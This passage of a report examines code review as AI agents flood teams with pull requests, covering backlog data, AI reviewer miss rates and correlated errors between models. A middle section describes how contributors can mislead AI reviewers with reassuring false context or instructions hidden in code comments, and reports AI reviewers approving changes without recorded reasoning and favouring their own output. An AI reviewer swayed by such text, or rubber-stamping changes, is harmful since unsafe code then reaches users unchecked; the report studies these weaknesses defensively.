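Delay also creates more work. While a change waits, other changes merge, and the author may have to update the waiting change to fit them. If the gate cancels approvals when the code changes, someone has to review it again.

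### What developers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 Microsoft developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Some of the survey questions asked how reviews had changed since AI-assisted coding began:

| Experience as a reviewer | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
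| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

Keeping up with reviews had become harder for 56 per cent and easier for 22 per cent. Descriptions had improved, probably because AI writes them and people often hadn't bothered to.

Only about 9 per cent of the people Newman and colleagues emailed took part, and each comparison in the table is based on roughly 250 to 300 answers. Developers who were struggling may have been keener to respond. But the gaps for oversized changes and less thorough reviews are large, and Microsoft, which sells coding agents, has no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

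Of all respondents, 82 per cent had used AI to review code, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that overloaded reviewers turn to AI, which would explain the link even if AI made nothing worse. The same reviewers might be even further behind without it. Reviewers spend some of the time they save checking the AI's comments, which 28 per cent found hard or slow to verify at least half the time.

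In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 140 of 202 coding-agent users (69 per cent) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. The sample came from social media and a paid survey site, so it may not represent developers in general. Only 21 per cent relied on another developer to review the agent's code, so many respondents were probably thinking of reviewing code they had prompted themselves. If they can't keep up, a colleague who also has to read code from their own agents is unlikely to do better.

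### What company records show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had no product to sell, and the company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

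The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the number of people reviewing rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Applied to every 100 pull requests at the start, those percentages give roughly the following:

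| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who commented | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore reviewing more changes than before and commenting on about two thirds more. But they couldn't keep pace with the agents, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the number of unreviewed lines probably rose even more.

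AI-written changes also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew 9 per cent more comments. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the AI-written changes, though those changes may also have been more complicated in ways that size doesn't capture.

Harm from this is harder to find. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps the unreviewed changes were mostly safe, or the AI reviewers, which covered 84 per cent of pull requests by the end, caught enough of the faults. But counting reversals misses most small bugs, because developers usually fix them without undoing the whole change. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

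Meta has had a similar increase. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year and significant lines per change by 106 per cent. Together, these suggest about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review. Adams, Banga and colleagues have a reason to stress the backlog, because the paper mainly presents Meta's system for approving low-risk changes automatically, but the system is for internal use.

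Releases also increase much less than the amount of code written. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, up to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines and made 2.8 times as many commits, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Review is one of several human steps between writing code and releasing it, and the study doesn't separate its effect from the others.

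In open-source projects, a few heavy contributors may account for many of the unreviewed changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author reviewed changes in AI research and development projects. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of counting every pull request equally, which suggests that a few prolific submitters caused it. The review rate was below 30 per cent for the people or accounts that submitted the most, AI-assisted or not. A project could therefore address much of the problem by limiting a handful of contributors.

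### Smaller changes and less code

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of those from other agents and from people, and that they waited longer for a first review. The obvious response is to split oversized changes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, only 18 per cent of respondents had seen a team block changes over a certain size or complexity, but more than half of those respondents put this among the two most helpful measures.

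Splitting a large change into smaller pull requests makes each one easier to review but doesn't reduce the total reading time. At 200 lines an hour, 12,000 lines take 60 hours to read, whether they arrive in ten pull requests or sixty. A reviewer who sees only one piece may also miss a fault in how the pieces work together.

Getting agents to write less code reduces the amount to review. They could probably write less, since 41 per cent of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said agents often over-engineered their solutions, and 65 per cent had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time. But halving the code in the example would still leave 6,000 lines a day for a team that can read 4,000.

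### Limits on open agent work

A team can also limit how much unreviewed code exists at once. When the limit is reached, nobody starts another agent task until a change is merged or withdrawn.

The average wait is the amount of code in the queue divided by the amount the team reviews per day. If the team of ten limits the queue to 8,000 lines, a change waits about two days. With no limit, the wait gets two days longer every day.

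The limit has to apply to the amount of code entering review. Limiting only how much each reviewer reads in a day prevents overwork but doesn't stop the queue from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output in high-stakes fields, proves that the backlog then grows without end whenever the work admitted exceeds review capacity on average.

Under an intake limit, the queue consists of tasks that nobody has started. This queue is easier to maintain than one of finished code, because a task description doesn't need updating every time another change merges. The drawback is that agents that could write 12,000 lines a day write only 4,000. The loss is smaller than it seems if the other 8,000 lines would have waited in a queue or gone live unread.

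Meta limits how many changes some of its agents can merge through automatic approval each day. The cap applies separately to each saved set of instructions for one kind of automated change. It is low by default, but sets with a good safety record can get up to 2,000 changes a day. Adams and colleagues describe the cap as a way to stop one set of instructions from flooding the system that merges code, so it isn't based on how much code people can read.

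### Moving the work back to the submitter

Agents have made it easy to submit a change and left the reviewer with most of the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls this "reviewability debt": if the submitter doesn't explain the change, test it and take responsibility for it, the reviewer has to do whatever the submitter didn't.

The most popular remedy in Newman and colleagues' survey was to expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them. Among measures that didn't depend on the reviewer using AI, 27 per cent of respondents put this in their top two, just ahead of giving reviewers more context about the author's intent (26 per cent). Newman and colleagues recommend that authors also run an AI review and address its comments before asking a person to review the change.

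The Cisco data offer some support. In about 15 per cent of the reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those. Authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes may have led reviewers to check only what the notes described. AgileConnection reports that a sample of 300 such reviews supported the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes and looked at other parts of the code. Authors who write notes may also be more careful to begin with.

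If prompters really read their agents' code, their reading time also limits how much they can submit. An engineer who reads for two hours a day at 200 lines an hour can submit 400 lines a day. Ten engineers would submit 4,000 lines, which is as much as they can review for one another in another two hours each. Giving every line two careful readings would therefore take each engineer four hours a day instead of two.

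*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, 118 of which had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74 per cent required human involvement and 51 per cent required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The requirement for human involvement is hard to enforce because a maintainer can't see whether a stranger has read the code. Asking the contributor a question about the code is a decent test, unless they pass the question to the agent.

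Companies can go further and count review work against whoever creates it. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) proposes recording reviewers' time, testing and rework as a "verification tax" on each change, and giving agents a budget of human attention as well as money. The three hours needed to review a 600-line change would then count against the team that submitted it, even if the prompter spent ten minutes on it. Bhati hasn't tested the idea, but it addresses a fault in targets like the one at He and colleagues' company, which counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for reviewing them.

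Charging for review by the pull request would encourage people to submit huge ones, and charging by the line would encourage them to cram code into fewer lines. Charging for the hours reviewers spend avoids both problems, but it would make reviewers who approve everything without reading it the cheapest.

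## What AI reviewers catch and how they can be misled

An AI reviewer could read the 12,000 lines a day that were too much for the team of ten, but it would miss many of the faults. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models to judge code that looked right but wasn't. The models accepted 45 to 78 per cent of it, depending on the model and its settings. The text around a change, such as its description or the author's job title, can also alter an AI's verdict even when the code is identical.

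### How an AI review works

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses to review its own code. In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 pull requests, and the median review took less than four minutes.

The system first collects the diff (the lines added and removed), the author's description, any comments, its own earlier findings and the team's instructions. It filters out files that aren't worth reading, such as most generated code. A change of up to ten lines normally goes to one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one that touches security-sensitive files, goes to up to seven specialists, which are AI agents with separate instructions on subjects such as security, performance and documentation.

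The specialists can search the rest of the repository. Their instructions list what to report and what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, reports only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and ignores theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Each finding is graded as critical, a warning or a suggestion.

A coordinating model then removes duplicates and drops findings that seem speculative or trivial, checking uncertain ones against the source code. A critical finding blocks the merge. The AI revokes its approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, but not for a single warning in an otherwise clean change. Cloudflare defines a warning as a measurable regression or a concrete risk, so the AI can approve a change after finding a real problem in it.

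When the author adds a fix, the system reviews the change again. If a developer has answered a finding with "won't fix", the system treats it as resolved. If the developer disagrees with a finding, the coordinator reads the argument and may accept it. Long exchanges could be a weak point, because *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that language models did worse as the number of review rounds increased.

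At Cloudflare, a human reviewer can override the AI by commenting "break glass", which happened on 0.6 per cent of pull requests. This low rate could mean that the AI rarely blocks good changes, or that it rarely blocks anything. Cloudflare doesn't report how many faults the system misses, and says the system isn't a replacement for human review. The AI struggles with the reasons behind a design, effects on other systems, and bugs that depend on timing.

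Some simpler systems give the model only the diff. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025), which describes how OpenAI built its own reviewer, reports that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code. Running code lets a reviewer test a suspected problem before reporting it.

### Missed faults and false alarms

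Every reviewer has to decide how sure it must be before it reports a problem. Suppose two AI reviewers each check 100 changes, 20 of which are faulty. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Faulty changes flagged | Faulty changes missed | Good changes flagged | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reviewer | 16 | 4 | 24 | 40% |
| Quiet reviewer | 6 | 14 | 2 | 75% |

Developers would probably prefer the quiet reviewer because it interrupts them eight times instead of 40 and is usually right. A colleague who also reads every change may still find some of the 14 faults it missed.

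The quiet reviewer is much worse than the noisy one as the sole approver. It approves 92 changes, of which 15 per cent are faulty, only slightly better than the 20 per cent with no review. The noisy reviewer approves 60 changes, of which about 7 per cent are faulty, but someone has to deal with its 24 false alarms.

OpenAI deliberately made its reviewer quieter, accepting slightly more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using tools that waste their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of reporting a finding as:

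P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take two hours to fix later, checking the finding takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm does another 30 minutes' worth of damage. The finding is worth reporting if it is at least 30 per cent likely to be right. If the bug would take 200 hours to fix, the threshold drops below 0.5 per cent. A reviewer with one fixed threshold will report too much for a hobby project or too little for a payment system. This calculation also assumes that a person will check the finding. When an AI is the only reviewer, code it has doubts about is approved unless it reports them.

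*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early OpenAI study, showed the same trade-off. It scored AI critiques on whether they caught bugs that contractors had inserted and whether they invented others. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs.

Current tools differ widely in how many issues they find and in what share of their comments match a known issue. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a rival tool, compared reviewers against 1,505 reference comments. Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max found 23 to 29 per cent of the issues in those comments, but only 7 to 8 per cent of its own comments matched one. OpenAI's Codex found 5 per cent of the issues, and 28 per cent of its comments matched one.

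Google's Gemini Code Assist is an extreme example of an AI reviewer that makes useful comments but misses most defects. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) rated 78 per cent of its comments as useful, but it found only 8 per cent of the known defects. A team that judged it only by its comments would think it was a good reviewer.

### Results on known faults

Shen and colleagues tested the Claude models as reviewers of 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a web framework. According to the study's final labels, 55 of the changes were wrong, and nearly all of these had passed the usual tests but failed stricter ones. The reviewers had the original request and the repository, could run code, and had to pass or fail each change. An effort setting controlled how much work they did.

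Pereira and colleagues traced each of 174 defects from 11 open-source Python projects to the pull request that introduced it. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had identified 136 issues. All three studies came out in November 2026.

| Reviewer | Known faults | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 55 wrong Django changes | 47% | 6% of correct changes rejected |
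| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | Same | 49% | 9% of correct changes rejected |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | Same | 51% | 11% of correct changes rejected |
| Gemini Code Assist | 174 merged defects | 92% | 22% of comments not useful |
| Median commercial tool | 136 issues found by experts | 53% | 56% of comments matched no listed issue |

The false-alarm figures aren't comparable between studies, because some count rejected changes and others count comments.

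The Claude results may overstate how often the models miss wrong changes. An AI check of the labels after the experiment suggested that for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request didn't require the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Without those 32, Opus at medium effort missed 9 of the remaining 23, or 39 per cent. Two of the three authors work on a product that uses this kind of AI review, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

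In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the AI had described the defect in its comments. An approval gate that checks only the verdict would allow these merges, though a person reading the comments might have stopped them.

Shen and colleagues calculate that roughly one in six Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong. At that rate, if Opus at medium effort is the only reviewer, about 9 per cent of the changes it approves will be wrong, compared with 17 per cent without it. That is a worthwhile improvement for about ten cents a review, but Opus alone is not a strong safeguard.

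Lowering the effort setting to save money makes the review worse. At low effort, Opus missed 67 per cent of the wrong changes. It appeared to rubber-stamp some changes, approving 18 without any recorded reasoning, of which six were wrong.

Opus may do better on a company's private code than on Django, where remembering the official fixes may have made it a worse reviewer. It could reproduce many of those fixes from memory. Where it remembered the whole fix, it accepted 64 per cent of the wrong changes at medium effort, compared with 27 per cent where it remembered only part. It may have compared the code with the fix it remembered instead of checking it properly, though the wrong changes in the first group may also have been harder to judge.

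The defects in Pereira and colleagues' study had all been merged, so any review at the time had missed them, which makes them harder to find than average. The best systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of all defects and nearly half of the most severe ones. Both models are well behind today's best, so these detection rates are probably out of date. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should help people review but not control merges.

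In Zhang and colleagues' test, some of the apparent false alarms were probably real problems. Three or more tools independently raised 41 concerns that the experts hadn't listed. Experts who assessed 150 AI comments from other pull requests thought 61 per cent of them identified real issues. Most of the paper's authors work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

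Zhang and colleagues also found that AI reviewers, like people, do worse on large changes. A score combining missed issues and false alarms was 28 percentage points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50, almost entirely because the tools missed more issues. Splitting up an agent's huge pull request should therefore help an AI reviewer too.

These miss rates are high, but human reviewers may be no better, judging by how often they missed the planted flaws in Braz and colleagues' experiment.

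### What happens to AI comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* compared human and AI comments in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. More than 95 per cent of the AI comments suggested improvements or reported defects. People also asked questions when they reviewed human-written code, using 31 per cent of their opening comments to try to understand the change, for example by asking why the author had removed something. These questions can reveal a mistaken assumption that isn't visible in the code.

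About 86 per cent of the conversations that AI reviewers opened ended after the first comment. On human-written code, 48 per cent of human reviewers' opening comments led directly to a related change, compared with 25 per cent for AI. When reviewers proposed specific replacement code, authors adopted 57 per cent of the human suggestions and 17 per cent of the AI ones.

Not all of the 83 per cent of AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt were wrong. The researchers examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that someone had replied to. Of these, 29 per cent were incorrect and 16 per cent were unnecessary, but in 24 per cent of cases the developer had fixed the problem another way. AI reviewers also proposed code far more often than people did, so their suggestions probably included more minor ones.

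OpenAI reports better results for its own reviewer, with code authors making changes after 53 per cent of its comments. The users were OpenAI's own engineers, the reviewer was trained to comment sparingly, and OpenAI sells it. The best tool in Zhang and colleagues' study scored even higher, at 76 per cent, but the study left out pull requests with no human activity after the AI's review, which were more than half of the total.

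None of these rates shows what the AI missed. Developers may also act on easy suggestions and ignore important ones.

### Reputation and wording

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, gave eight language models identical code with different information about it. The main test used 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and 435 harmless counterparts. For three of the models, the table shows how much the share of vulnerable pieces flagged rose, in percentage points, when the information was alarming instead of reassuring.

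| Alarming or reassuring information | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author is a new junior developer, or a leading security engineer | −1 | −4 | +18 |
| Missing a flaw could cause a breach, or false alarms delay work | +14 | +21 | +35 |
| An earlier scan found the code vulnerable, or safe | +28 | −9 | +41 |

The wording of the task affected all eight models in the expected direction. Author reputation had little effect on the commercial models but a large effect on most of the open ones. GPT-5.2 flagged fewer of the vulnerable pieces of code when told that a scan had already found a vulnerability.

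The alarming information didn't make the models better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. False alarms rose by almost exactly as much as detections. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 judged vulnerable code safe until it was told that a security expert had written it. It identified the actual flaw in only two of those cases. Telling an AI reviewer to be more suspicious may therefore just produce more warnings.

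These models judged short pieces of code without running anything, and newer models may be harder to sway. A reviewer that runs tests should also be harder to sway, because test results don't depend on who wrote the code.

Human reviewers are swayed by reputation too. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code with different labels. When the label said the author was junior, the engineers rated the code as slightly lower in quality, less readable and less secure, but they left about as many comments. A label saying the author had used AI made no detectable difference. Butler and colleagues didn't report whether the seniority label changed which bugs the engineers found.

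Other studies have found similar effects outside the laboratory. On GitHub, projects accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender wasn't visible, and less often when it was. Reviewers may not notice that the author's identity influences them. In an eye-tracking study, every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2 per cent said they had.

Wording also influences human reviewers, as the security instructions in Braz and colleagues' experiment showed. There is no good common measure of how easily people and AI models are swayed. But a company that uses one AI model for every review has the same weakness in every review, while human colleagues differ in whom they trust and what they question.

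A dishonest contributor could exploit this. In a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues surrounded vulnerable code with false but reassuring information. In the worst case, this hid 97 per cent of the vulnerabilities that a model had previously detected. Telling the models to ignore everything except the code didn't solve the problem.

### Instructions hidden in a change

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is reviewing as text, so it may follow something that looks like an instruction in a code comment or pull request description. This is called prompt injection. A payment clerk who found "already checked, please release" printed on an invoice would know that it came from the supplier, but an AI reviewer might not recognize that a similar note in the code is part of the material under review.

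Cloudflare labels each part of the AI's input and removes those labels from anything the author writes, so that the author can't pass off a description as another part of the input. This is a sensible precaution, but persuasive text in the description can still reach the AI. Cloudflare doesn't report how often the defence works.

Shahriar and colleagues cite research showing that filters and added safety instructions can detect or neutralise many explicit attacks, and that leading models have become resistant to hostile comments in code. Their own simulated attack, however, contained no instructions to the model, only reassuring statements of the kind found in ordinary pull requests, so a filter designed to catch commands would have little to detect.

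Companies can reduce the risk by giving the AI reviewer less information from the author. The reviewer doesn't need the author's name to judge whether code works. It also doesn't need the author's account of earlier test results, because the approval gate can get those directly from the testing system. The author's description of the change is harder to leave out, since the reviewer needs information about what the change is meant to do. A company could take that from the original request instead, if someone other than the author wrote it.

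It could also run the review twice, with and without the author's description, and ask a person to look at the change if the verdicts differ. The second run is cheap at Cloudflare's average cost of $1.19 a review. Running the review twice wouldn't help if the misleading text is in the code itself, because the AI would read it both times.

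## When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Two reviewers who each miss 30 per cent of defects would both miss only 9 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. They usually do worse than that, because a defect that is hard for one reviewer to spot tends to be hard for the other. Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes, so a second AI reviewer adds less protection than you would expect from its miss rate.

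### Why two miss rates don't multiply

Let m(x) be the chance that a reviewer misses defect x. It might be 2 per cent for an obvious typo and 90 per cent for a subtle timing bug. The average over all defects, E[m], is the reviewer's ordinary miss rate. If two reviewers of the same kind work separately, both miss defect x with probability m(x)², so over all defects:

P(both miss) = E[m²] = (E[m])² + Var(m)

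The variance, Var(m), measures how much the defects differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so multiplying the two miss rates gives the best possible result, which occurs only if every defect is equally hard to find. In these invented cases, each reviewer misses 30 per cent on average:

| Chance of missing each defect | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|
| 30% for every defect | 9% |
| 5% for half of the defects, 55% for the other half | 15.25% |
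| 100% for three defects in ten, 0% for the rest | 30% |

The middle figure is the average of 0.05² and 0.55². The reviewers in that case don't talk to each other or copy each other's work. But if the first misses a defect, the defect is probably a hard one, so the chance that the second also misses it rises from 30 to 51 per cent.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) develops this idea for programs instead of reviewers. Separately written versions of a program tend to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies it to finding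 faults.

For two different kinds of reviewer, A and B, covariance replaces variance:

P(both miss) = E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B)

Covariance can be negative when A is good at finding the defects that B misses. Suppose half of the defects are logic errors and half are security flaws. A misses 5 per cent of the logic errors and 55 per cent of the security flaws, and B does the reverse. Each still misses 30 per cent of defects overall, but only 0.05 × 0.55, or 2.75 per cent, are missed by both.

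Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software. Twenty-seven students looked for 16 planted faults by reading the code, and 36 others looked for the same faults by testing the programs. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how pairs would do:

| Pair | Both miss | If misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
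| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |

Testers missed more faults than readers on average (48 per cent against 43), yet a reader was better paired with a tester than with another reader. One fault got past 94 per cent of the testers but only 15 per cent of the readers, while readers missed several others more often than testers did. The study covered only sixteen faults and a group of students, so its figures are imprecise, but it shows that the best second check isn't always the one with the lowest miss rate.

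### The author's mistakes count too

A reviewer can only miss a mistake that the author has made. If a(x) is the chance that the author makes mistake x, and m(x) is the chance that the reviewer then misses it, the average number of mistakes that get through is the sum of a(x) × m(x) over all possible mistakes. This number is highest when the author often makes the mistakes that the reviewer tends to miss.

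Reviewer A from the example misses 30 per cent of an even mix of logic errors and security flaws. A would miss 10 per cent of an author's faults if nine tenths of them were logic errors, and 50 per cent if nine tenths were security flaws. A miss rate from a benchmark can therefore be far too low for a particular author.

An agent reviewed by a copy of itself may be near the bad end of that range. Coding agents usually run tests and fix the mistakes they notice before they open a pull request. The remaining mistakes are mostly ones the agent didn't notice, and a second copy of the same model may not notice them either.

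### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

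Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

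Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

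About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two are equivalent in exact mathematics but not with the limited precision the programs used. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder, or that compilers and tests had already removed the more individual mistakes. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

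The experiment started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs and also rejected independence.

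Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, but their claim was narrow. They concluded that failures weren't independent for this particular program, and they never said that multiple versions were useless. All these experiments used students, so professionals might have shared fewer mistakes.

### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

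Changing the programming language made almost no difference to the number of joint failures. Shape of Code counted them separately for each language and got 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust, so nearly all of the troublesome inputs made programs fail in all three. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous.

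Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed 387 times and a group of three failed 131 times, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. A second opinion can therefore still be useful when errors are correlated, though less useful than if they were independent.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from the same model, the figure was below 30 per cent.

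Both studies tested AI models as authors. Reviewing is a different task, but a model that would have made a mistake itself is probably less likely to notice it in someone else's code.

### Shared errors and self-preference

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

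Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of that agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, since good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But if the trend is real, using two of the best models doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

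Shared errors also distort how models grade each other. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

This can happen without favouritism, though it can look like it. Other research has found that language models prefer their own output, which would add to the problem. Hiding the author's identity might reduce that preference, but it can't help a reviewer catch a mistake it shares with the author.

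### Reviewing with the same model or a different one

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 116 programming problems. Each model wrote a solution to every problem, then each model reviewed both sets. A reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected one.

| Author | Reviewer | Faulty programs fixed | Working programs broken |
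|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

Codex fixed as many of Claude's faults as Claude did but broke many more working programs, so a different model is not always the better reviewer. Claude fixed more of Codex's faults than Codex did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer, so its advantage may have come from ability rather than from different blind spots.

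Xiang and colleagues recommend submitting Claude's code without review. In their set-up, the reviewer could replace a working program with a broken one. Their advice fits an approval gate less well, because a reviewer who can only comment or refuse may waste the author's time but doesn't break the code directly.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. A fresh Claude session and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each reviewed the set. Claude missed 63 per cent of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57 per cent. Both models missed the same 43 per cent, compared with the 36 per cent expected if their misses had been unrelated. When Claude reviewed the set twice, 57 per cent of the errors were missed both times.

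The mixed pair was clearly better than two Claude reviews, but not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. As in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of using a different model is hard to separate from the benefit of using a better one. On code alone, a single Claude review scored higher than a GPT-5.4 review, even though Claude had written the code.

Song's experiment also can't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes unintentionally, because Claude planted the errors in separate sessions. An automated matcher decided which errors a reviewer found, and the original output of the Claude reviews no longer exists. The exact miss rates are therefore less reliable than the finding that the two models found partly different errors.

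### What else a company can change

A company that can't use or doesn't want to pay for a second model might run the same model again with a different prompt. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the prompting strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. A different prompt probably won't help much unless it changes what the reviewer looks for, as the security instructions did for Braz and colleagues' human reviewers.

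Changing the context means starting the review in a new session, so that the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the code. This is easy and sensible, but Song found little benefit. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines errors found with false alarms, reviews in a new session scored 28.6 and reviews in the original session scored 27.1, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking for a second review in the original session scored lower, at 21.7.

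Giving the second party a different task has the strongest theoretical support. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if repeating either of two methods would work equally well, using each once is better than using one twice. For code, one AI could read the change while another writes tests from the original request without seeing the code. The railway experiment suggests that this sort of split can lead to fewer shared mistakes than if the two parties' errors were independent, but it involved people, and none of the AI experiments described here tested such a split. Splitting the tasks also wouldn't help if the request itself is wrong.

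### Do panels of AI reviewers solve the problem?

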